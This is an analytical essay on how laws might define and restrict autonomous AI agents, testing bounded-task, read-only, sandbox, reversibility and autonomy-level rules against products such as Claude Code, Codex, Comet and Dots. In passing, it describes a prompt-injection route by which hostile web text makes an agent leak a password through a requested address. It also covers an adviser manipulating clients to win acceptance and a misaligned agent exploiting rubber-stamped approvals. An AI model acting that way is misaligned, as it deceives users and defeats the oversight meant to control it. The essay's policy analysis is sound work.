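The verdicts on deep research and Kosmos are generous, because a 30-minute estimate doesn't force a run to stop, and a flat price limits only the customer's bill, not the computing the seller uses. A strict inspector would ask OpenAI and Edison to publish enforced limits, which both could probably do without changing how the products work. The verdict on deep research applies only to the stand-alone version; inside Codex, deep research would get the same verdict as Codex.

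Kosmos does well on this test even though it works for up to 12 hours without supervision. Comet might finish a purchase in minutes, but it needs a cap to qualify. This result follows from a definition that concerns whether the work ends, though it may seem perverse to anyone worried about what an agent can do to a bank account.

For six of the ten products, compliance would mostly mean adding limits and removing some settings. Only Dots would lose their central feature, since OpenAI sells them as always on.

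### Barnett's critique and what happened next

Drexler wrote before general-purpose language models dominated the field, and this affects what an inspector can learn from a model. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that the 2019 report had missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett's impression from the report was that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended this.

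Barnett illustrated the difference with invented costs. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate the most profitable ones first. Suppose instead that a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. Ten tasks then cost $1.009 trillion, and almost all of that is spent before the first task is automated. Once the general model existed, the tasks would be automated in quick succession.

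Barnett also concluded that only a few companies could afford to train the best models, and that a flaw in one of those models could spread to every product built on it. He still agreed with much of Drexler's account. He expected some specialisation to survive because a smaller model adapted to one task is cheaper to run.

The main consequence for a services-only rule is that the model no longer sets the bounds. A 2019 translation system could do little except translate, so the model itself limited the task. A foundation model can translate a sentence, repair a fault or work through the night, depending on the scaffold and the instruction. Drexler accommodates this in a later essay on what he calls open agencies. He separates the roles in an organisation of AI systems from the models that fill them, and says that large, highly capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The bounds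 then come from schedules, budgets and accountability.

In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, Barnett called GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, "just a bounded service" of the kind Drexler had described. A critic replied that companies were selling language models as services for business reasons and that "things are trending in the agent direction", and suggested making forecasts and checking them in two years.

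The critic was right on the narrow question of what companies would sell. Two years later, all three coding agents on the panel were on sale and OpenAI was launching ChatGPT agent. Barnett's point about concentration also fits the panel, since OpenAI makes four of the ten products.

The critic's larger claim was that AI was becoming one unified entity, with copies that share values and memories and have no internal conflicts. The evidence from the products is mixed. Dots learn from individual users, so their memories differ. Claude Code and Codex can have a second model or agent review the first one's actions, much as Drexler expected critics and monitors to check other systems. But a reviewer from the same model family may share the flaws of the system it reviews, which is the danger Barnett identified. Another participant in the discussion proposed that models from different developers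 check each other's work.

### Agentic workflows and standing agents

Drexler still holds the same view of the technology's direction. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of two years of essays that was online by January 2026, he writes that "agentic" workflows organise "task-focused behavior rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". His model is a large human project in which planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose among them, and operational units carry out tasks with defined scopes and budgets. Other people monitor the results, and the plans change accordingly. He argues that AI systems could fill many of these roles without any system pursuing an open-ended goal.

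Much of the panel fits this description. Devin takes a job and returns a pull request, and Kosmos takes a question and returns a report. The customer sets the task, though both systems choose many of their own steps.

Standing agents fit this test less well. A Breeze agent that starts whenever a customer record changes has a job with no end date, although each workflow is limited. Similarly, an office worker may process invoices indefinitely, but each invoice is a bounded task. Drexler could reasonably call this task-focused behaviour, because the business has chosen the trigger and filled in the template, and the agent has no reason to look for other work.

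A Dot has more discretion because it can find its own tasks, such as the refund on the discounted television. That ability is its selling point, so "task-focused" describes it poorly. It still works for a client, which meets the first part of Drexler's definition of a service, but neither the range of possible tasks nor the period of work has a limit.

Dots weaken Drexler's description of where the industry is heading, but they don't refute his main argument, which is that ambitious projects don't *require* free-running agents. He accepts that people may build such agents. Dots also help with a question he has mostly left aside, which is when people would want agents even if powerful non-agentic systems were available. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, lists this among the topics missing from Drexler's work. The television example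 suggests an answer, because a service has to wait for a request and the buyer didn't know there was anything to request.

A company could rebuild part of this as a service by selling a price watch that covers one purchase, expires after 30 days and reports any discount to the buyer. That would have recovered the money on the television, but it would not have caught the scheduling clash that Shipper's Dot noticed unless Shipper had thought to order that check too.

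### Bounds that do not bind

A limit can satisfy the wording of a rule without restraining anything. A customer could give an agent a billion tokens and a deadline ten years away, and an inspector would have to agree that both its time and its resources were bounded. The law could set maximum figures to prevent this. Drexler's reasoning suggests that a run should be too short, and its budget too small, for gathering extra resources to be worthwhile. An agent with ten minutes to repair a fault has little use for a second server, but an agent with a year might find one very useful. The right maximums would also change over time, because a faster system can do more in an hour.

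Limits are harder to apply to work that renews automatically. ChatGPT agent could produce a report every Monday indefinitely, and each report would still be a bounded result. Carlini's compiler project was likewise a series of separate sessions, with a script repeatedly starting new ones. If the law limited each session to one day, such a project could continue for years without breaking the limit.

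Lawmakers could treat linked runs as one, as the panel table does. This closes the gap but also covers a harmless weekly sales summary. They could instead require each run to start without any memory of the last. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post recommended a similar engineering practice of splitting the work into small subtasks, erasing the model's inputs after each one, and using ordinary code to control the overall process. The requirement works poorly as a legal boundary for coding agents because the repository is a form of memory. Each new session can read the code, comments and notes that earlier sessions left there.

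The most workable fix is probably to make a standing assignment expire after a fixed period, or once it has used a total budget, unless a person renews it. Users might start clicking "renew" without thinking, as they do with other notices, but an agent that its owner had forgotten would still stop by default, whereas the overnight coding agent continues until somebody remembers it. With this change, the repository watch and the Breeze agents could pass the test, as could a version of Dots that needed regular renewal.

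A more basic objection is that none of these limits changes the model. Drexler's safety argument concerns what developers optimise a system to do. If training rewards finishing a task quickly and with few resources, the system gains nothing from long-term plans. A token cap that a customer adds later stops the run, but it doesn't make the model inclined to use fewer resources. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Nate Soares argued that systems able to complete long projects will also tend to behave as if they want things. If he is right, a model trained for week-long projects may show the same tendencies in a ten-minute job.

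In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler answers that models learn goal-directed behaviour as patterns that the context activates. Developers select models for task performance, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. He accepts that unbounded goals could lead a system to seek resources and protect itself, but considers such goals a design choice, not a necessary result of high capability. The disagreement is about what training produces, so an inspector can't settle it by reading a customer's time limits. At most, the limits reduce how much a system with an undesirable tendency can do in one run.

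### Short tasks with large consequences

A bounded task can still have enormous consequences. A system might spend 20 minutes writing a plan to reorganise or sabotage a country's electricity supply. The run would have an end condition, a deadline and a budget, so the rule would permit it. In *The Platform*, an essay on how AI could speed up the design and construction of complex systems, Drexler argues that even a scheme that "would span decades and mobilize vast resources" is the product of a bounded task, because the system that generates it can stop once the plan is written. People would examine and compare such plans and discard most of them.

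This reply depends on people remaining free to reject the plan. Drexler's 2019 report explains how the choice of training objective could help. Suppose an adviser's plan has value *V* if the client accepts it, the alternative has value *W*, and the probability of acceptance is *p*. An adviser optimised for the final outcome maximises

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Whenever *V* is greater than *W*, this adviser can raise its score by persuading the client, perhaps dishonestly, because persuasion increases *p*. An adviser optimised only for *V*, the value of the plan if the client accepts it, gains nothing from manipulation because *p* no longer affects its score. Drexler warns that competition may still favour advisers whose plans are merely appealing. An inspector would also need to know how the developer trained the system, which the three questions do not cover.

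The definition also doesn't protect against a client with bad intentions. Drexler says that services could empower such people, and a rule against open-ended agents would not stop someone from ordering a harmful plan. Criminal law and restrictions on particular services would have to prevent that. The electricity example is therefore a strong argument against relying on the test alone, though it gives little reason to abandon the test, which is meant to identify systems that don't stop.

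The difficulty grows when software also carries out the plan. A planning service could send its output to a hundred other services, each with its own deadline and budget, and a monitoring service could order a new plan whenever the results fell short. Every component would pass the test. Drexler acknowledges that combinations of services could reproduce the behaviour of a single powerful agent, and that risky behaviour could emerge from services that nobody designed to act together. He prefers that people choose among the plans before any is carried out. The test's three questions don't cover that choice, so a services-only rule would need a separate requirement for it.

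## Test of what the system can change outside the conversation

Another way to draw the line is by which files, accounts, machines and people a system can affect, regardless of how long it runs. A time limit and a budget determine when an agent stops, but not what it can damage before then. Mitchell and colleagues single out agents that run code they have written themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe a much more restricted system, which answers questions and has no goals or direct means of acting.

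### Who controls what on the ladder

For each level of their ladder, Mitchell and colleagues also state what people still control. The last column of the table adds an example.

| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Everything | Copilot inline completion |
| Router | When a function runs | How each function works | A two-way switch in a customer-service program |
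| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run | A chatbot that looks up a train time |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist | Comet |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code | Nothing | Claude Code, on a literal reading |

Mitchell and colleagues base their security argument on the difference between the last two rows. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can prevent a danger in advance, for instance by blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code could write the missing function itself, and so cause breaches the developer never foresaw. They also warn that operations that are safe individually can be harmful in combination, and that an agent might design a process that overrides a guardrail.

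"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues for human control by citing a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The incident is a good argument for a human check before an irreversible act, but a weaker one for drawing the line at writing new code, since a system could launch a missile through an ordinary tool call.

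Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They asked for shared definitions of levels of autonomy, reliable ways to override agents and better methods of checking safety, but not for a statutory ban.

### The code-running rule, read literally

The top level in their table is a model that "creates & executes new code". A ban worded that way would cover every coding agent on the panel. In the scikit-learn run that Anthropic published, the model wrote and ran a short script to reproduce the bug, so it reached the top level before it had fixed anything. An approval prompt would not change the classification, because the model would still have written the script.

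The same words would cover some ordinary chatbots. If a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model may write a few lines of Python, which the chat service runs in a sandbox to produce the chart. The model has then created new code and the system has executed it, although nothing outside the sandbox has changed.

"Code" is also hard to define. If a tool runs commands, the input the model gives it is already a program. A database query can delete a table, and a spreadsheet formula is a small program. A developer could therefore unintentionally put a system at the top level by giving the model a single tool.

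Comet would pass. Staufer and colleagues found that all five browser agents in their index act by clicking, typing and moving between pages, none of which requires new code. HubSpot's Breeze agents would also pass if they used only functions HubSpot had already written. The rule would therefore prohibit Kosmos, which analyses data in its own environment, but permit a browser agent logged in to its user's accounts.

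It would even cause a problem for the ladder's source. Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face adapted the levels from the company's announcement of smolagents, a software library for building agents. A blog post about that announcement, *Agents, agents, better agents…*, describes the library's agents as ones that "write actions in code".

Mitchell and colleagues presumably meant something narrower. Their introduction defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a chart script in a closed sandbox. Under that definition, there may be nothing to prohibit. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents "are not yet in operation". Read literally, the rule prohibits six of the ten products, but with the qualification about constraints it might affect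 only the least restricted modes of Claude Code and Codex. Legislators would have to specify which constraints count.

### A system that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues say that agency comes from three properties: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. In their example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. They argue that loss of human control requires all three properties, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger.

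Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, eliminates the goals and greatly reduces the affordances. It takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and returns the probability that *Y* is true given *X*. Training aims at a single correct probability for each question, so that the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the reader. It keeps no memory of earlier questions. In *Introducing LawZero*, the post that announced his non-profit research organisation, Bengio described the aim as "completely non-agentic".

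A law that required systems to have neither goals nor means of acting would probably rule out the entire panel. Bengio and colleagues write that a language model trained only to model human text has no goals, but that developers typically add them by training it to follow instructions and win human approval. An inspector can check which tools a model has but can't look inside it for goals. The more practical law is therefore a read-only rule, under which a system may read and answer but not change anything outside the conversation.

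The stand-alone version of ChatGPT deep research would pass, since it searches, reads and returns a report. So would Copilot, which changes a file only when the programmer accepts a suggestion. Claude Code could pass in plan mode, and Codex could pass in a sandbox that allowed no writing. A Breeze agent could pass if the customer let it read records but not edit them. Devin, ChatGPT agent, Comet and Dots would fail, even with an approval prompt before every action, because the rule is about what the system can change, regardless of who approves it.

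Some companies already separate advice from action in this way. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out five levels of permission for agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. At the second level, an agent may recommend but a person carries out every step. At the third, the agent acts under supervision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a level like the second, at which an agent may analyse and propose but "cannot itself cause a consequential effect". *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) found that several safety-critical organisations are stricter and deliberately confine AI to local code completion, which is close to what the control case does.

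### Where reading becomes acting

The read-only rule is hard to apply to web searches because every search sends a request to somebody else's computer, which normally records it. The address of a web page can also carry data. If an agent can read private email and visit any address, hostile instructions on a page could make it put a password into the next address it requests. The owner of the other computer would then have the password, even though the agent had edited nothing. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists searching among the actions that separate, auditable code should handle, with a guardrail to withhold risky answers.

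A workable read-only rule would probably allow web searches but separate them from private data, or limit which addresses an agent could contact. Deep research on public sources would still pass. The version in Work and Codex, which can draw on a user's files, would need more restricted web access.

Reports can also have effects outside the conversation. A research agent might return a script that its reader copies and runs, and a faulty or malicious script does the same damage whether a person or an agent runs it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a sandboxed AI can influence the world through the people who read its answers. The rule therefore prevents direct harm by the agent but not harm through a reader, which happens more slowly and gives the reader a chance to notice the fault.

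That protection disappears if software replaces the reader. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve a goal, have a scaffold carry out each answer, and feed the results into the next question. The model would still only answer questions, but the combination would be an agent. An inspector who examined the seller's product would find it lawful, so the law would also have to cover customers who connect a read-only service to their own tools.

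Kosmos is a harder case because it writes and runs code for its own use. The code creates files and uses computing power outside the conversation, so a strict reading of the test would prohibit Kosmos. But the customer receives a report, as with deep research. Banning Kosmos would remove a tool for the kind of scientific work that Bengio and colleagues want AI to accelerate, and would do little to protect anything outside Edison's computers.

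### Three narrower rules

A law that let systems write and run code inside a sandbox, provided that only a report or a proposal left it, would allow Kosmos and chatbots that draw charts. It would also allow Codex if Codex could not cross the sandbox boundary. Claude Code would need similar confinement, since it usually works on the user's own machine. Devin already has a separate cloud computer, but its access to websites would have to be read-only, and the law would have to treat a pull request as a proposal.

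A sandbox limits what an agent can change only if the effects of its actions stay inside the sandbox. ChatGPT agent works on a virtual computer, which protects the user's laptop, but an order placed through its browser reaches a real shop. Staufer and colleagues call the restriction of Breeze agents to internal databases and tools "a natural sandbox", but those databases hold live customer records, so a mistaken edit affects the business immediately. Inspectors would also have trouble finding evidence, since only nine of the 30 agents in the index have a documented sandbox or virtual machine.

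A rule that allowed only reversible actions would restrict coding agents less. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent committing changes to a source-control repository, where earlier versions remain available. By contrast, nobody can undo a command that has already altered a chemical process. Devin, Claude Code and Codex could still edit code under this rule, but they would need limits on deleting files that have no backup and on sending data elsewhere. A leaked password can be replaced, but there is no similar remedy for a leaked medical record.

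Coding agents would come close to the line when their work reached customers. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to merging and deploying it without supervision. Each higher level requires more evidence that the agent's work is sound, and an agent whose results deteriorate loses its level automatically. Under a reversibility rule, an agent could lawfully edit a separate copy of the code, but deploying it might not be lawful, because restoring the old version would not refund any customers the new one had overcharged.

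The reversibility rule would be hard to apply to agents that use other people's websites. A shop or an airline decides whether to cancel an order, so neither OpenAI nor Perplexity can promise that an action is reversible. Under the rule, Breeze agents could still edit records that keep a history of changes, but they could not email a customer.

The third option is to prohibit payments and messages to third parties. This addresses Mitchell and colleagues' concern that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. Every product on the panel could continue in some form. ChatGPT agent and Comet could fill a shopping basket and leave the user to pay. A Dot could draft the refund request for the television, but the buyer would have to send it. Breeze agents for sales and support would lose much of their purpose, though HubSpot could still sell agents that tidy records.

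A ban on outside messages would also affect programmers, because a pull request to an open-source project is a message to strangers. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, found that several already refuse contributions from unsupervised agents, though they accept AI-assisted work. One of them, Starship, prohibits any "unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop". A rule about payments and messages would not stop an agent from deleting its own customer's database.

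In the table, "depends" means that a product would pass once the seller or customer had switched off some of its functions or access.

| Product | No running of its own code | Read-only | Writing only in a sandbox | Reversible actions only | No payments or outside messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot inline completion | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Devin | Prohibited | Prohibited | Depends | Depends | Depends |
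| Claude Code | Prohibited | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| OpenAI Codex | Prohibited | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ChatGPT agent | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Depends |
| Perplexity Comet | Permitted | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Depends |
| ChatGPT deep research | Depends | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Kosmos | Prohibited | Prohibited | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
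| HubSpot Breeze agents | Permitted | Depends | Prohibited | Depends | Depends |
| OpenAI Dots | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Depends |

In the first column, the verdict on Deep research depends on a setting, because it would fail if it ran a script to analyse or chart its findings. The verdict on Dots in that column is a judgement based on their design, since an agent with its own cloud computer would almost certainly end up running code.

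### Ability and permission

The differences between the columns support the objection that the code-running rule tests the wrong thing, because the scope of an agent's permissions matters more than its ability to run code. An agent that can write any program in a sealed sandbox may be unable to harm anyone outside it, while an agent with only a money-transfer tool could empty an account without writing any code.

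Zheng and colleagues base their scheme on this distinction, rating what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do on separate five-level scales. An employee, similarly, might be able to sign a contract but lack the authority. The ability rating caps the permission level, which managers choose after considering the possible impact, whether the action is reversible, and who would be accountable. At their own company, Zheng and colleagues restricted a data-engineering agent to a lower level than its abilities would have allowed.

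Mitchell and colleagues are closer to this position than the top level of their scale suggests. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?*, a companion post from Hugging Face, bases its case for semi-autonomous agents partly on the tasks available to them and on how people control them, which are both questions of permission.

But permission is easier to change than ability, because a customer can widen it with one setting. A hijacked agent can also misuse whatever access it already has. Separating permission from ability assumes that the limits on access hold. Code that a model writes inside a sandbox might exploit a flaw in the sandbox, and a model that is better at finding such flaws is more likely to succeed. For the products on the panel, a well-enforced limit on access seems a better legal test than a ban on running code, but it may not be enough for the superhuman systems that worry Bengio and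 colleagues, which could get around it.

Their later work tries to solve this with a guardrail that assesses actions one at a time. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a non-agentic model to estimate the probability of harm if the system acts, *p*₁, and if it abstains, *p*₀. The guardrail withholds the action if

log[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − log[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] > *α*,

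where *α* is a threshold set in advance. If acting raised the probability of harm from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the left-hand side would be about 2.3 in natural logarithms. A threshold of 2 would block the action and a threshold of 3 would allow it. The safety argument covers hidden goals in the predictor but excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

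This approach permits agents, so long as a trustworthy predictor checks what they do. Bengio and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that narrow agents, such as those that drive cars or run drug-discovery robots, might be safe if their abilities and range of actions were limited. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio described an agentic Scientist AI as the next step in his research after the guardrail. If a law followed his 2025 design and allowed only read-only systems, it would prohibit the system he now plans to build.

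## Test of the user's role while the system works

Limits on an agent's access don't determine what the user does while it runs. Two programmers can give the same coding agent the same tools and the same task, and one may approve every command while the other leaves it unattended. A test of the user's role could permit the first run and prohibit the second. The test comes from Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

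### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues explain their levels with one imaginary agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same throughout. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

At L1, the user does the research and the agent helps when asked, for instance by suggesting search terms or summarising a report the user has open. At L2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. For example, the user might do the data analysis and delegate the reading. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.

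At L3, the agent does most of the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences, such as which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The user can request changes but may not be able to take control directly. At L4, the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. At L5, it produces the whole report alone. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise affect the work.

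| Level | User's role | Controls the product must offer | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent acts only on request or with approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other and see the same record of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot's coding agent |
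| L4 | Approver | The agent requests approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| L5 | Observer | An emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Both L5 examples are research projects. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist attempts to automate research from start to finish.

The boundary between L3 and L4 depends on the kind of question an agent asks. Before writing a report, the L3 agent might ask what the user wants it to contain, whereas the L4 agent proposes a short document with bullet points and waits for the user to accept or reject that format. A ban starting at L4 would therefore require inspectors to distinguish consultation from confirmation.

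Feng and colleagues give a reason to doubt that L4 and L5 agents differ in how dangerous they are. They consider the risks similar for an agent that can earn money on its own and one that can do so once its user gives a simple approval.

The five-level scale is meant to be used to certify agents, not to ban them. A developer would submit a working agent with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level, and an outside body would test the agent before issuing a certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, also adopts the five levels and attaches stricter controls to the higher ones.

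The proposed method for measuring an agent's level would work badly as a legal test. The evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without help and rates it L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it does. This measures how much help the agent needs, but the scale is supposed to describe how much user involvement the agent's design allows. A better model could move a product from L3 to L5 even if the developer keeps every approval prompt. An inspector would learn more from a log of what the agent asked its user and when.

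### A related scale adapted from driving

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapted the car industry's levels of driving automation. Their scale describes how much of the work a system can do without its principal, the person or group directing it:

- A.0: the system can act only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: it can do a single task automatically.
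- A.2: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must be ready to take over at any time.
- A.3: it can do most tasks but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- A.4: it can do everything alone in certain circumstances.
- A.5: it can do everything without oversight.

They rate the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, at A.2 and a Waymo driverless car at A.4. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets A.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, so a ban that started at A.3 would also prohibit AlphaGo.

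Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this result by rating a system's autonomy alongside its power to affect its environment, the complexity of its goals and its generality. AlphaGo scores low on the last three. They consider full autonomy "not a desirable goal" unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its abilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

The numbers on the two scales do not match. Staufer and colleagues, who used both to select products for the AI Agent Index, treat A.3 as equivalent to L2. A statute that prohibited "level 3 autonomy" without naming a scale could therefore mean two different things.

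### Autonomy ratings in the AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues rated the 30 products in their index on the L1 to L5 scale, and Feng co-wrote the index. They began with 95 candidates and kept widely used, general-purpose products that could reach at least L2. Seven team members filled in the entries, each covering the same kinds of information for every product. According to the AI Agent Index, developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Because the index relies on public information, the ratings describe how products are supposed to work more than how customers use them.

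Autonomy varied with the type of product. Chat assistants ranged from L1 to L3 because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Browser agents reached L4 to L5 and gave users little opportunity to intervene during a run. Business agents were rated L1 to L2 while an employee chooses the triggers, actions and safeguards, but often L3 to L5 once deployed, when an incoming email may start them without anyone's involvement.

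One product can also cover most of the scale. The AI Agent Index rates ordinary ChatGPT conversations at L1 to L2 and deep research, available in the same application, at L3 to L5. The Index warns that people who use a single interface for both answers and actions may not anticipate when a request will have real consequences.

Some ratings are debatable. The AI Agent Index puts Codex at L1 to L3, partly because it always returns to the user for further instructions. But the same entry quotes OpenAI as saying that Codex interrupts the user only to leave its workspace or rerun something outside the sandbox, which is close to the definition of L4. Two competent inspectors could therefore rate Codex differently, and under a ban on agents at L4 and above, the rating would determine whether OpenAI could sell it with its usual settings.

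### Verdicts for three possible bans

A ban could start at L5, L4 or L3. If it started at L5, a regulator would have to decide how literally to read the definition. Feng and colleagues write that the user of an L5 agent can get involved only by switching it off. Taken literally, that describes few commercial products, and a seller could escape the ban by adding a message box. Staufer and colleagues read the level more loosely, rating a Breeze agent at L5 when an event starts it automatically and it works without approval.

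The verdicts below use this looser reading, so L5 includes any mode in which an agent can do all its work without consulting anyone. "Depends" means a product would pass if its seller or customer switched off the more autonomous modes.

| Product | Published rating | Ban from L5 | Ban from L4 | Ban from L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot inline completion | None; fits L1 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
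| Devin | L4 | Permitted | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| OpenAI Codex | L1–L3 | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| ChatGPT agent | L2–L4 | Permitted | Depends | Depends |
| Perplexity Comet | L4–L5 | Depends | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| ChatGPT deep research | L3–L5 | Depends | Depends | Prohibited |
| Kosmos | None; fits L5 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
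| HubSpot Breeze agents | L5 when triggered automatically | Depends | Depends | Prohibited |
| OpenAI Dots | None; L4 or L5, depending on the user's rules | Depends | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry goes no higher than L4 because the program still asks for clarification when it needs to. Claude Code's result under a ban starting at L5 is "depends" because a script can run it in bypassPermissions mode with nobody present to answer. The same is true of Codex with full access.

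Kosmos is the only product that a ban on L5 agents would prohibit outright, although it can change almost nothing outside Edison's computers. Feng and colleagues accept that L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, so they might well object to banning Kosmos. A Dot could stay on the market if its user had to approve consequential actions. The test of a bounded task gave the opposite result for both products.

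A ban starting at L4 would allow agents that consult their users during the work but prohibit those that mainly ask for permission. A ban starting at L3 would leave only Copilot unaffected. Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT agent could still be offered as collaborators that share the work with a user who stays at the keyboard.

### The prompt at the checkout

ChatGPT agent and Comet can do the same shopping but receive different ratings. The index entry for OpenAI's agent bases its range of levels on three features. The user can take over the browser and hand it back, as at L2. The agent can ask for feedback, as at L3, but sometimes goes ahead if none arrives, as at L4. It stops for approval at the checkout. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Agent handles my most annoying tasks*, the agent compared hotels, drew up an itinerary and filled in the booking forms for a family trip to San Diego, then waited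 for the reviewer to press "confirm".

The AI Agent Index leaves open whether Comet is L4 or L5 because its annotators had never seen Comet ask for approval. The user could only pause or stop it. If Comet bought groceries without asking, a ban starting at L5 would prohibit Comet but permit ChatGPT agent.

Perplexity changed this in November 2025, before the index's cut-off date, but the entry does not mention the update. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* reports that Comet now needs explicit permission before it logs in to a site or completes a purchase. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* adds that users can decide how the assistant behaves. If users can't turn the new prompts off, Comet belongs at L4 and a ban starting at L5 would not apply to it. Perplexity could therefore have changed whether such a ban applies by adding permission prompts,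 without changing the model or its access to the user's accounts.

A checkout prompt protects the user's money. But by the time it appears, the agent has already picked the shop, products and quantities, and a hurried user may look only at the total. It also comes too late for some attacks, such as the specially written links that extracted data from Comet's connected services without requiring a purchase.

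### How people supervise agents in practice

An approval prompt provides oversight only if somebody considers the request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise agents, using data from Claude Code and from the public API through which other companies' software uses Anthropic's models. Claude Code provided complete sessions, including a sample of 500,000. The researchers also drew 998,481 tool calls at random from the API, but could not link them into runs. To protect customers' privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

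Anthropic timed each Claude Code run from when the model started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one run in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. This length did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed to the rise. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

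Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had Claude Code approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users move from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

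The API data cover a wider range of agents, though software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Actions that seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000 actions.

Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

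The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none. But Anthropic can't see whether a customer's employees review the work later. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, not real operations. The data also come from one company, and long coding jobs count for more because each involves many tool calls.

The law could make an approval requirement less burdensome by requiring a person's approval only for irreversible actions. Based on these figures, fewer than one tool call in 100 would then need a prompt. But the agent or its scaffold would have to recognise which actions are irreversible before executing them.

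### Whether users read what they approve

Feng and colleagues worried that users in the approver role would stop paying attention and start "meaningless rubber stamping". They also asked whether a misaligned agent could exploit this to win approval for risky actions. Later figures from Anthropic support the concern about attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

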